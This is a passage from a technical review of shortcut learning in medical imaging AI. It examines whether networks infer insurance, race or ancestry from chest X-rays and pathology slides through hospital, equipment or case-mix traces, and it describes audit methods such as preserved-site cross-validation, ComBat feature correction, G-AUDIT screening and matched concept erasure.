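Using the insurance signal improves a network's predictions more when the training data are more imbalanced. Jabbour and colleagues built an extreme case in which every training image with pneumonia came from a Medicaid patient and every image without it came from a patient not on Medicaid. Here p is 1 and q is 0, so the insurance signal alone would predict the label with an AUC of 0.70. They then tested the network on patients among whom pneumonia and insurance were unrelated. It did substantially worse than a network trained on balanced data, though still better than chance. Real datasets are less imbalanced, but the experiment shows that a network can exploit even a weak signal.

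Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether insurance information affects diagnosis. Earlier work found that models more often miss disease in Medicaid patients, but this gap can arise even if the models don't use insurance information.

### Illness, body build, equipment and care setting

The signal may come from undetected illness. "No finding" means that software found none of a fixed list of abnormalities in the radiologist's report, so a patient with that label can still be ill. Pyrros, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Racial/Ethnic Health Disparities Using Deep Learning From Frontal Chest Radiography*, compared the vascular disease that a network predicted from chest X-rays with the disease codes in patients' records. Among 485 hospitalised COVID-19 patients, the excess of predicted over recorded disease was slightly larger for patients from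 more deprived areas. In a second group of 814 outpatients, the excess was associated with language and race, and was smaller in Black and Hispanic patients, but it was not significantly associated with deprivation. These results give modest support to the idea that X-rays of poorer patients show more unrecorded illness.

A network could also use body build to predict insurance if obesity is more common in one insurance group. Jabbour and colleagues' network detected a BMI of 30 or more with an AUC of 0.91. Chen and colleagues' demographic models did not include BMI.

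The signal could also come from the machine or the department. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, whose hip-fracture study appears below, note that Americans who cannot afford care elsewhere may bring chronic or minor complaints to an emergency department. Chen and colleagues included X-rays taken from the front and from the back, and the view often differs between bedridden patients and those who can stand. View cannot be the whole explanation, because Adleberg and colleagues used only the standing view and still predicted insurance, although the patients' age may have helped. As with race, the grid experiment cannot show whether the signal comes from anatomy or equipment.

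### Hospital processes in hip X-rays

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, show how much a diagnostic model can rely on such traces of care. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system in New York, 3% of which showed a fracture. A network already trained on everyday photographs turned each image into 2,048 features, which they condensed into ten numbers. They then fitted simple models that used these numbers to predict fracture, 5 patient traits (age, sex, BMI, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital process variables.

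All 20 models beat chance. The AUC was 1.00 for telling apart the two most common scanner models, 0.98 for the scanner's maker, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture. The process variables included the radiologist who read the image and the delay between the X-ray and its reading. These could not have affected the image, which already existed, so the models must have predicted them through something else, such as the scanner or the department.

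These variables also predicted fracture. A model given only the hospital process variables that staff knew when they took the X-ray reached 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it. To find out whether the image model detected fractures or merely their circumstances, Badgeley and colleagues kept the 207 test images with fractures and chose about as many without, in four ways:

| How the researchers chose images without a fracture | AUC for fracture |
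|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all five patient traits | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient traits and hospital processes | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model was no better than guessing. The matched images still differed in whether a bone was broken, and a second model, built in Australia by Gale and colleagues, kept an AUC of 0.99 after matching, although fewer variables were available for its patients. That model cropped the image to the hip joint and examined the crop at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai model had 299 × 299 pixels for the whole image, ten numbers that mostly described the scanner, and 572 training images with fractures. Its dependence on hospital processes reflects those choices rather than a general property of fracture detectors.

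An auditor who matched only on age and sex would have seen an AUC of 0.76 and approved the model. The order of matching also affects which variable seems responsible. Matching on symptoms happened to equalize the fracture rates on the two busiest scanners, so part of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may be due to the scanners.

### Diet in knee X-rays

In 2024 Brandon Hill and colleagues used a similar weakness to train networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans, an absurd task described in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from a US arthritis study, according to Medical Economics' *AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer*. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the networks' accuracy as moderate. The saliency maps highlighted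 parts of the knee.

The researchers attribute the result to differences in equipment and to markers of the clinic, not to any effect of beans on the knee. Diet may well vary with where people live, and therefore with which clinic takes the X-ray. When the researchers tried to remove such cues, the networks relied on others, and the improvement was marginal. One network could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

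Insurance is a more plausible thing to predict from an X-ray than beans, since poverty affects health. But the signal behind an AUC of 0.70 could come from either the body or the clinic. Chen and colleagues' later revision describes the signal as "physiologically mediated imprints of social conditions", but their experiments cannot establish this.

### A test that would separate the explanations

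An auditor could adapt the hip-fracture design by pairing publicly and privately insured patients of the same age in years, sex and race, then also matching them on BMI, and then on scanner, view, exposure, department, order priority and year. After each step, the auditor would retrain the network and compare its AUC with that of a network trained on equally many unmatched patients, because matching discards data. Repeating the steps in a different order would show how much of each drop in AUC comes from information the variables share.

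Matching cannot balance unrecorded illness. Dropping Medicare patients and comparing Medicaid with private insurance would remove most of those who qualified through disability. Radiologists who did not know the patients' insurance could also reread the "normal" images, and later diagnoses could reveal disease missing from the first report.

Comparing X-rays of the same people taken on two machines within a few days is a more direct check on equipment. Their income and build would hardly change, so a consistent shift in the insurance score between machines would point to the equipment or the setting, provided their illness had not changed either. If the AUC fell to 0.5 once equipment and setting were matched, the network would have been relying on differences in where patients receive care. If some signal remained after every step, body build would be an unlikely source and undetected illness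 a more likely one, but Hill and colleagues' networks are a reminder that an unmeasured feature of the clinic could still be responsible.

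## Testing whether pathology slides reveal race or ancestry

Networks can predict race from tissue slides, though less accurately than from chest X-rays. In collections from many hospitals, much of the apparent accuracy can come from recognising the hospital. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) predicted genetic ancestry from breast cancer slides with an AUC of 0.798, but the AUC fell to 0.507 when no hospital supplied both training and test slides. Studies of slides from a single laboratory avoid part of this problem and still find a moderate race signal in some organs, strongest in skin.

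### How a slide model combines thousands of tiles

A digitised slide can contain billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into small square tiles. The skin slides described below yielded 9,647 tiles each on average. A foundation model turns each tile into a list of features, but the label applies to the whole slide, and nobody has marked which tiles are relevant to it.

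Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a way to combine the tiles that many slide models now use. If hₖ stands for the features of tile k, the model computes a weighted average

z = Σₖ aₖ hₖ

and passes z to a classifier. A small network sets the weights:

aₖ = exp(w · tanh(V hₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(w · tanh(V hⱼ)).

The matrix V and the vector w turn each tile's features into a single score, and training adjusts both along with the classifier. The exponentials convert the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If three tiles score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the other two get about 11% each. In a "gated" version, the model multiplies the tanh term by a second learned term between 0 and 1, which lets it represent more complicated relations.

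Earlier models mostly took a plain average of the tiles or the maximum of each feature. A plain average dilutes a tumour that fills 20 tiles out of 8,000, whereas learned weights can make those 20 count for more. Researchers can also map the weights to see which tiles contributed most to the average, although a high weight doesn't prove that a tile changed the prediction. The pooling step doesn't use each tile's position on the slide.

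Pooling also preserves any trace that a laboratory leaves on the whole slide. Suppose that one hospital's stain shifts the features of every tile by the same amount s. Because the weights sum to 1, the pooled features become

Σₖ aₖ (hₖ + s) = Σₖ aₖ hₖ + s.

A small tumour has much effect on the classifier only if its tiles receive high weights, whereas the stain shifts every tile and so has its full effect whatever the weights are.

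### The site signature

To make a slide, technicians freeze the tissue or fix it in formalin, slice it, and stain it with haematoxylin and eosin, dyes that colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. Hospitals differ in how they fix the tissue, which dye formulations they use, how long they apply them, how they calibrate their scanners, and how they compress the images. These differences contribute to the site signature.

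Howard and colleagues trained networks to identify which hospital had submitted a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas. Across six types of cancer, the average AUC ranged from 0.964 for squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. Networks given the patients' clinical characteristics instead of the slides averaged only 0.623, so recorded differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of the result.

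The researchers also built an artificial signature, using breast cancer slides from a single hospital to limit interference from real laboratory differences. They trained a network to pick out 23 target patients from a group of 69. Changing the hue, saturation and brightness of all the target slides by up to 5% was enough for the network to identify these patients with an AUC of 1.00. Converting the slides to greyscale lowered the AUC only to 0.934.

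The features that pathology foundation models extract from slides also reveal which hospital the slides came from. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 models on Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides. They predicted each tile's hospital from the tiles with the most similar features, and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each hospital, was 0.91 to 1.00. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that the features of ten models predicted the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer.

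Grisi and colleagues also measured whether tissue type or hospital was the stronger signal. They compared each tile's distance to tiles of the same tissue type from other hospitals with its distance to tiles of the other type from the same hospital. In 13 of the 20 models, the typical tile was closer to those of its own tissue type. But in every model some tiles were not, ranging from 9% of tiles in one model to 99% in another. Such tiles make it easier for a classifier to use the hospital as a shortcut if one hospital contributes mostly tumours.

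Models that represent a whole slide at once show the same pattern. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of slide features from one such model, TITAN. Pairs of slides from different hospitals had an average similarity of 0.233, out of a maximum of 1. The average was 0.506 higher for slides from different patients at the same hospital, and 0.669 higher for slides from the same patient. Sharing a hospital therefore accounted for about three quarters of the extra similarity between two slides from one patient. Some of that probably reflects disease, because the atlas's hospital codes generally also separate types of cancer.

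### Keeping each hospital on one side of the split

Hospitals serve different populations, so a model that recognises the hospital can predict ancestry. In the atlas's breast cancer collection, the University of Chicago was the only hospital where most patients had African ancestry. If a set of hospitals treated 65% of one ancestry group and 5% of another, predicting ancestry from whether a patient was treated at one of them would give an AUC of 0.80 without any information from the tissue.

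The usual evaluation, three-fold cross-validation, does not expose this. Researchers divide the patients into three folds, train on two, test on the third, and rotate. Each fold normally contains patients from every large hospital, so a rule such as "this shade of purple means African ancestry" also works on the test slides. Keeping each patient in a single fold does not prevent this. Zhang and colleagues found a benchmark whose training and test sets shared no patients, yet every hospital in the test set also appeared in the training set.

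Howard and colleagues' alternative, preserved-site cross-validation, puts all of a hospital's patients in the same fold. A random assignment of hospitals could leave one fold with nearly all the patients of African ancestry, so an optimisation program chooses the assignment that minimises

E = Σ_f Σ_c (Σ_s m_sc n_sf − N_f / k)².

Here m_sc is 1 if hospital s belongs to fold c and 0 otherwise, n_sf is the number of patients at hospital s in ancestry group f, N_f is the total number of patients in that group, and k is the number of folds. Each hospital must belong to exactly one fold. If a collection with 90 patients of African ancestry is split into three folds, each fold should get 30 of them, and a fold that gets 40 adds 100 to E.

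The effect on ancestry prediction differed sharply between cancers:

| Cancer | Patients | AUC, hospitals shared between folds | AUC, each hospital in one fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 905 | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Lung, squamous cell | 422 | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Colon and rectum | 483 | 0.883 | 0.795 |

Some tasks were no harder under the new split. Breast cancer models predicted HER2 status, a marker that guides treatment, equally well under both splits, and head and neck cancer models did the same for tumour grade. Across 58 characteristics of patients and tumours, AUC fell by an average of 0.069, but it changed little for most features that pathologists can see under a microscope.

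Howard and colleagues looked for the shortcut directly in 20 University of Chicago patients, 17 of African and 3 of European ancestry. Models trained with standard folds, which had learned from other Chicago slides, more often mislabelled tiles from the European patients as African. A hospital shortcut would produce this pattern. The evidence is weak because it depends on three people and the significance test treated 2,206 tiles as independent.

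Preserved-site folds can also hide a real biological link if it exists at only one hospital. They correct the measured performance but don't fix the model. Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* that a network trained this way can still learn the signatures of its training hospitals and rely on them.

### Why stain normalisation was not enough

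Stain normalisation adjusts each image's colours to match a common standard. If it removed the site signature, researchers could keep the ordinary split. Howard and colleagues tried two standard methods, Reinhard and Macenko normalisation, and two forms of greyscale. After each one, networks still identified the hospital with an average AUC above 0.85 in every cancer type. Ancestry prediction in breast cancer still became drastically worse under preserved-site folds, whichever method they used.

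The signature includes texture as well as colour. Howard and colleagues measured texture by how often pixels of particular brightness lie next to each other, and found that normalisation hardly reduced the differences between hospitals. Texture can reflect fixation, scanning and compression as well as the tumour itself, so removing it would destroy diagnostic information. Murchan and colleagues got a similar result with newer feature extractors. With their strongest extractor, CTransPath, the AUC for identifying the hospital from colon cancer slides was 0.970 before Macenko normalisation and 0.969 after it.

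They had more success by correcting the features instead of the pixels. Their method, ComBat, comes from genetics. For each feature, it estimates how far a hospital's values are shifted (γ) and stretched (δ) relative to the overall mean α, then reverses both:

corrected value = (original value − α − γ) / δ + α.

With CTransPath features, ComBat lowered the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.970 to 0.580. Correcting the shift alone lowered it nearly as much as the full correction, as one would expect if each hospital adds a roughly constant amount to every tile's features.

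### The colorectal exception

In colorectal cancer, ancestry had remained predictable under preserved-site folds, but ComBat lowered the AUC for race on the atlas's colon cancer slides from 0.835 to 0.471, which is no better than chance. The models still predicted microsatellite instability, a DNA repair defect with visible effects on the tumour, about as well as before (0.667 before and 0.669 after). When Murchan and colleagues used features from a network trained on everyday photographs, ComBat removed much less of the hospital signal, and race remained predictable. In stomach cancer, the AUC for race fell from 0.813 to 0.627, so some signal remained.

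These results suggest that the colorectal signal reflects the hospital after all. Preserved-site folds might not reveal this if several hospitals use the same scanner or staining protocol, because their shared signature would appear in both training and test folds. The colorectal collection also came from fewer hospitals, and it accounted for all seven characteristics that Howard and colleagues could not balance well across folds.

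But ComBat can remove real tissue differences along with differences in staining. If one hospital treats mostly Black patients, any real difference in their tissue becomes part of that hospital's average, which ComBat subtracts. The ComBat figure may therefore understate the tissue signal, while the preserved-site figure may overstate it. The two studies also used different labels. Howard and colleagues predicted genetic ancestry in colon and rectal cancer, while Murchan and colleagues predicted recorded race in colon cancer only, with race missing for 36% of patients.

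### Skin slides from one laboratory

*Predicting Patient Self-reported Race From Skin Histological Images with Deep Learning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used a cleaner approach, with 5,266 skin slides from 2,471 patients of the Mount Sinai system in New York. The tissue came from several sites, but a central laboratory stained every slide and scanned it on the same model of scanner. This removes most of the site signature, but not differences in how each site took biopsies or which patients it treated.

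The researchers extracted features with four foundation models, trained an attention model on each set to predict five categories of self-reported race, and averaged the results. They repeated the experiment with progressively stricter control of disease:

| Slides included | Patients | Overall AUC | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All skin specimens | 2,471 | 0.702 | 0.789 | 0.770 | 0.596 | 0.795 |
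| Diseases rebalanced | 2,032 | 0.671 | 0.742 | 0.754 | 0.560 | 0.724 |
| Skin diagnoses only | 800 | 0.663 | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.640 | 0.570 |

Haemorrhoids may partly explain why the model seemed to identify Asian patients best at the first stage. Among Asian patients, 61% had haemorrhoids, largely because about half of this group came from one site. If 10% of the other patients had haemorrhoids, a classifier that detected only haemorrhoid tissue would identify Asian patients with an AUC of about 0.76.

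In the second stage, the researchers rebalanced the haemorrhoid cases and removed gangrene and conditions related to sun damage, which were unevenly spread between Black and White patients. In the third, they kept only patients whose diagnostic codes indicated inflammatory skin disease, skin cancer or benign skin growths. This removed all haemorrhoid cases, and the AUC for Asian patients fell to 0.570.

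The size of that last fall is uncertain because only about 58 of the remaining 800 patients (7.2%) were Asian, and a fifth of them would be only a dozen in the validation set. The four foundation models' AUCs ranged from 0.481 to 0.650. Still, the fall had already begun at the second stage, when the sample was much larger, and haemorrhoids are a convincing explanation for it.

The signal for White and Black patients remained even though the final dataset was a third of its original size. Disease could still explain some of this signal, because the codes in the last stage cover skin cancers, which are more common in White patients. The codes also record what a doctor suspected when ordering the test, not what the pathologist found.

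### Testing the epidermis

Chen, Verma and colleagues examined the epidermis, the outer layer of skin that contains most of its pigment, to locate the remaining signal. Pathologists labelled example tiles, and a classifier used these to find epidermis on the other slides. The attention model had separate weights for each racial category, so the researchers could compare the weight each category gave to epidermis and to other tissue. In the strictest dataset, epidermis received significantly more weight than other tissue for the White and Black categories only. For the Asian category, it received less.

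They then removed the epidermis tiles from the validation slides, and the AUC fell by about 0.05 across the racial groups. When they kept only the epidermis tiles, the model did as well as before or better for some groups, although epidermis made up less than a fifth of the tiles on 85% of the slides.

The epidermis is therefore a rich source of information about race, but not the only one. For White patients, the model kept about five sixths of its advantage over chance when its score fell by 0.05 from 0.799. The researchers did not retrain the model after removing the epidermal tiles, and a retrained model might have recovered more from the deeper layers. Melanin is an obvious candidate for the epidermal signal, but the researchers did not measure it. Sun exposure and biopsy site also affect the epidermis.

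### One health system, 25 organs

The same group extended the method to other organs in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, using 1.3 million slides from 257,322 Mount Sinai patients. Staining and scanning were again centralised. For each organ, the researchers trained attention models on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest, repeating this with ten random splits.

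| Attribute | Organs | Mean AUC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 19 | 0.828 | 0.594 (pancreas) | 0.970 (stomach) |
| Age group | 25 | 0.733 | 0.545 (pancreas) | 0.882 (breast) |
| Self-reported race | 25 | 0.662 | 0.526 (pancreas) | 0.793 (skin) |

The figures for sex exclude organs such as the prostate and ovary. For race, the stomach (0.776), colon and rectum (0.759) and breast (0.750) came closest to skin. Race could be predicted from colorectal tissue even though one laboratory processed all the slides, which bears on the dispute above. Averaged over organs, the models identified Black patients best (0.753), followed by White (0.720), Asian (0.679) and Hispanic patients (0.619).

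Low scores do not show that an organ lacks the information, since they may reflect small samples or training choices. The pancreas had the fewest cases, 925, compared with more than 60,000 for the colon and rectum. An earlier conference abstract by Chen, the study's first author, reported a mean AUC of around 0.61 across the three attributes on a dataset of about the same size, while the later figures average 0.73. The age results may be slightly too high because the researchers split those data by case rather than by patient, so one person's tissue could appear in both the training and test sets.

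The first control was class balancing, or training the model on equal numbers of cases from each group. It lowered the mean AUC by 0.006 for sex, 0.007 for age and 0.018 for race. This rules out uneven group sizes as the main explanation, but balancing does little to control for differences in disease between groups. If Asian patients have more haemorrhoids, for example, that difference remains after balancing.

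The other two controls deal with diagnosis. The researchers used a language model to extract the diagnosis from each pathology report and then grouped similar diagnoses into clusters. They calculated the AUC within each cluster and averaged the results in proportion to cluster size:

AUC within diagnoses = Σₖ (nₖ / N) Aₖ,

where Aₖ is the AUC in cluster k, nₖ its number of cases and N the total. A model that only recognised diagnoses would score about 0.5 by this measure if each cluster contained a single disease. In fact, the mean AUC fell by only 0.010 for sex, 0.022 for age and 0.012 for race. In skin, where diagnosis and race were most closely linked, the AUC for race fell from 0.793 to 0.762.

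For the third control, the researchers retrained the models on small groups of cases with similar diagnoses, one case from each racial category, so that recognising the diagnosis would not help a model tell the members of a group apart. The mean AUC for race fell from 0.662 to 0.594, mostly for reasons unrelated to diagnosis. Models trained on groups assembled without regard to diagnosis reached only 0.607, partly because grouped training presented the cases differently and limited how many the model saw. The effect of diagnosis is the difference between the two grouped methods, which was 0.013 on average and 0.030 in skin, where the AUC for race was still 0.728.

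Both diagnosis controls suggest that broad differences in disease account for a small part of the race signal, but they cannot rule out finer differences. The skin cases were grouped into only ten clusters, so two patients in the same cluster could have different diseases, or the same disease on the face and the foot. The researchers mention evidence that doctors biopsy psoriasis at different rates in different racial groups, which could change the kinds of lesion that reach the laboratory. They also split the data by patient rather than by hospital, so differences in biopsy practice or case mix between Mount Sinai's sites may contribute to the signal.

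The researchers caution that predicting race from a slide does not show that a clinical model uses race. Unequal accuracy, which Harvard Medical School reported for four pathology models in December 2025, does not show this either. The map of 25 organs indicates where a demographic shortcut is possible, and an auditor might reasonably start with skin, stomach, colon and breast.

### Separating laboratory, case mix and tissue

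An auditor can test the three sources in turn, starting with the hospital. The auditor trains one model with ordinary folds and another with preserved-site folds, keeping the training sets equal in size and similar in racial composition. If the AUC falls to about 0.5 with preserved-site folds, as it did for breast cancer, the signal depended on the hospital, through either its laboratory or its mix of patients.

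To find out whether staining and scanning or case mix produced the high AUC, the auditor can have one laboratory cut, stain and scan new sections from the stored tissue, then repeat both splits. If the ordinary folds now give an AUC of 0.5, the original staining and scanning were responsible. If the ordinary folds still give a high AUC and the preserved-site folds do not, case mix is more likely, although traces of the original fixation would also remain. When one hospital supplies nearly all the patients from a racial group, no split can separate race from hospital, and the auditor needs slides from other hospitals.

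If the AUC holds up under the hospital split, the next step is to match patients on specific diagnosis, body site, type of procedure, age and sex, and retrain. As in the insurance test, the retrained model is compared with one trained on an unmatched sample of the same size. The difference between their AUCs measures how much case mix contributes.

Tissue is the leading explanation only if the signal persists after both steps. The auditor can then remove one tissue layer at a time, retrain after each removal, and check that the result holds on slides from a second laboratory. The auditor also needs to measure any proposed cause separately. If melanin explains the skin result, for example, the AUC should fall sharply among patients with similar amounts of melanin in the epidermis.

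## Testing whether a diagnosis depends on the demographic signal

Some models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays and retinal photographs depend on a patient's age, sex or race. Sharma found that classifiers for an enlarged heart relied on age and sex. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) found that a race shortcut contributed to unequal error rates for the same condition. To run the tests behind these findings, an auditor may need only the dataset, or may need the model's scores, its internal features, or the means to retrain it.

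### Screening the data before training

G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, looks for possible shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it (ICT Health, *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*, July 2026). *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool scores each recorded attribute on utility (how much it reveals about the diagnostic label) and detectability (how well a network can recover it from the image). A model can exploit an attribute only if the attribute has some of both.

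Utility is the mutual information between attribute A and label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The tool rescales the result so that 1 means the attribute determines the label. In the two-clinic example, uncertainty about sickness is 0.72 bits. Knowing the scanner removes 0.05 bits and knowing the patient's insurance removes 0.02, so the screen would correctly rank the scanner above insurance. A utility as small as 0.05 can still matter, since the scanner alone gave an AUC of 0.66.

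To measure how detectable an attribute is, the researchers divide the data into folds, train a network on all but one fold to predict the attribute, and record its predictions for the remaining fold. They repeat this for every fold, then compute the mutual information between the true and predicted values. If the attribute correlates with disease, the network might guess it by recognising the disease, so they train separate networks on patients with and without the disease. They don't split patients by outcome when the recorded data are causes of that outcome, as in predicting deaths in intensive care, because doing so would create a false association. For example, among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have been ill, even if injury and illness are unrelated in general.

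Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin photographs, with malignancy as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image size and year are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic, and networks could recover them even after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives an example in which a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic used different cameras, and the cancer clinic's pictures often included a ruler. A model could therefore learn to associate the camera and the ruler with cancer. Skin colour, by contrast, was moderately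 detectable but did not help predict the label in this dataset.

Age was hard to detect partly because the test required the network to place each patient in one of 18 five-year bands. Distinguishing older patients from younger ones is much easier and could be enough for a shortcut, so an auditor should also test broad age groups.

To estimate the possible harm from a given level of utility, the researchers added an artificial mark that agreed with the label in most images. They trained a diagnostic model on these images, then tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility matched that of the three top-ranked attributes, the AUC was about 0.2 lower than on images where the mark agreed with the label as it had in training. This is a rough worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and its meaning was completely reversed. *Data AUDIT*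 (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, reports that in tests using hundreds of models trained on data with planted marks, the screen reliably found even nearly invisible marks.

In a test on doctors' notes, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex for two of three tasks. But specialty can itself be a demographic proxy, since in these records all obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of paediatric patients were Black.

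G-AUDIT cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real sign of disease, since both help predict the label and can be detected in the data. It can only examine recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues tested it on skin photographs, clinical notes and intensive-care records, not on X-rays or tissue slides. It does not examine a finished diagnostic model, so an auditor can use it to choose which attributes to investigate but not to determine whether a model uses them.

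### What an auditor can learn from scores alone

An outside auditor who has only a model's scores and each patient's diagnosis and demographics can build the balanced test sets that Glocker and colleagues used on CheXpert. The auditor draws patients at random, with repeats allowed, so that the racial groups match in size, age and disease rate.

On MIMIC-CXR, the model wrongly labelled 25% of Black patients' abnormal scans as "no finding", compared with 19% for White patients. After balancing, the rates were 21% and 20%. A gap remained for effusion (fluid around the lungs). The model detected 80% of cases in Black patients and 85% in White patients, and gave false alarms on 16% of Black patients' scans without effusion and 22% of White patients'.

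Both effusion rates were lower for Black patients, as would happen if the model generally gave them lower scores. A race shortcut could cause this, because effusion appeared in 16% of Black patients' training scans and 27% of White patients' training scans. Milder effusions or differences in imaging could also cause it.

Glocker and colleagues also tested their CheXpert-trained model on MIMIC-CXR and their MIMIC-CXR-trained model on CheXpert. The gaps hardly changed, which they took as a sign that the gaps came from the test sets and not from bias learned in training. But both models could have learned the same shortcut, which weakens this evidence. "No finding" was more common among Black than White patients in both training sets (10% versus 8% in CheXpert, 40% versus 29% in MIMIC-CXR).

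Balancing a test set by resampling can also make results look more precise than they are. The CheXpert test set had 312 scans of Black patients labelled "no finding". The 95% confidence interval for the share the model recognised was 80% to 88% before resampling and 80% to 82% afterwards, although resampling added no new patients.

Sharma proposes two further statistics for auditors who have only scores. One is ρ, the rank correlation between disease score and age among patients without the disease. A higher rate of disease in older people cannot directly produce this correlation, because nobody in the comparison has the disease. The other is the drop in AUC when the auditor compares only sick and healthy patients of similar age:

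D = AUC(all patients) − AUC(age-matched patients).

If an auditor matched on clinic instead of age in the two-clinic example, D would be 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16.

Sharma applied both to glaucoma scores from RETFound, a foundation model for photographs of the retina. In PAPILA, a set of 420 eyes whose healthy patients are younger than those with glaucoma, ρ was 0.26 and D was 0.042. In ODIR-5K, a set of 6,713 eyes where age and glaucoma are only weakly associated, they were 0.11 and 0.012. Further training of part of RETFound on PAPILA made the model more dependent on age without making it noticeably more accurate. Its ρ rose to between 0.47 and 0.50 and its D to about 0.10, while its AUC went from 0.826 to between 0.827 and 0.837 in three runs.

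A high ρ alone does not establish a shortcut, because healthy ageing may produce changes that resemble early disease. Sharma compared the ten healthy PAPILA eyes with the highest glaucoma scores to the ten with the lowest. The high-scoring eyes were 15 years older on average, but the hollow in the optic disc, which glaucoma enlarges, was similar in size in both groups. This suggests a shortcut, but a sample of 20 eyes could easily miss a modest difference.

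### Inspecting the features

An auditor with access to a model's features can check whether disease and demographics lie along the same directions. Glocker and colleagues show why this matters using an example of coloured shapes described by two features, where colour depends on the sum of the features and shape on their difference. A probe trained on the features that identify colour will also identify shape perfectly, although shape is irrelevant to colour.

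What counts is how the prediction layer weights the features. If w stands for those weights and μ₁ and μ₀ for the average features of two patient groups, the groups' average scores, before conversion to the 0–1 scale, differ by

w · (μ₁ − μ₀).

When this product is zero, the average difference between the groups' features does not affect their average scores, even if a probe can easily detect that difference.

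Glocker and colleagues apply principal component analysis to the 1,024 features, which finds the directions along which the features vary most. They plot patients along the first four directions, colour the points by disease, race and sex, and test whether the groups' distributions differ. If racial groups separate along the same direction as disease, the model may be using race.

Groups may also separate in the plots because one has more disease, so the groups compared should have similar disease rates. In a test set of tens of thousands of scans, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so an auditor should look at its size. The plots can suggest where a model might rely on the demographic signal, but showing that it does requires an intervention.

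### The matched erasure test

Concept erasure is one such intervention. The accuracy it costs can reflect either a shortcut or an overlap, as in the glaucoma example in the first section. Sharma's test tries to distinguish them in five steps:

1. Using the training patients, subtract the average features of one sex from those of the other. Do the same for patients aged 60 or over and those under 60. The results are two directions, one for sex and one for age.

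2. Adjust the directions so that they are perpendicular and have length 1. If u₁ and u₂ are the adjusted directions, remove them from each patient's features x:

   x̃ = x − (x · u₁)u₁ − (x · u₂)u₂.

3. Train a new linear disease classifier on x̃ and test it on other patients. The cost of erasure is the AUC before removal minus the AUC after it.

4. Randomly reassign the patients' ages and sexes, build two new directions from the shuffled data, and repeat the erasure. Removing any two directions can lower accuracy a little, and this control measures by how much.

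5. Pair each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of the same age. Repeat the previous steps on these pairs, and subtract the average shuffled cost from the matched cost to get the excess cost. Average the result over 20 random pairings.

A simplified model shows why matching helps. Suppose that a patient's position t along the age direction depends on age a, disease y (1 if present, 0 if not) and random noise:

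t = αa + δy + noise.

The average difference between sick and healthy patients is then α times their age difference, plus δ. The first term allows a shortcut, and δ is the overlap. Matching patients by age removes the first term but leaves δ, so erasure should still reduce accuracy if there is an overlap.

Sharma repeated the erasure on all patients, using LEACE, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. LEACE makes the smallest change to the features, in the least-squares sense, that removes all linear correlation with an attribute. No linear classifier can then recover the attribute from the data used to fit the erasure. LEACE can also remove age as a continuous quantity, which the two-group method cannot. On PAPILA, a linear model could still explain 9% to 19% of the variation in age after Sharma's projection, and none after LEACE.

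Erasing age and sex lowered diagnostic AUC more than the shuffled control did in all 12 combinations of model and task. On PAPILA, AUC fell by 0.032 to 0.090, but the drop disappeared among 79 age-matched pairs. The classifiers still detected glaucoma in the matched eyes with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80, so they had learned real signs of the disease as well as the shortcut. For effusion on chest X-rays, AUC fell by 0.013 to 0.022, and age matching removed about 95% of the drop.

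### A cost that survived age matching

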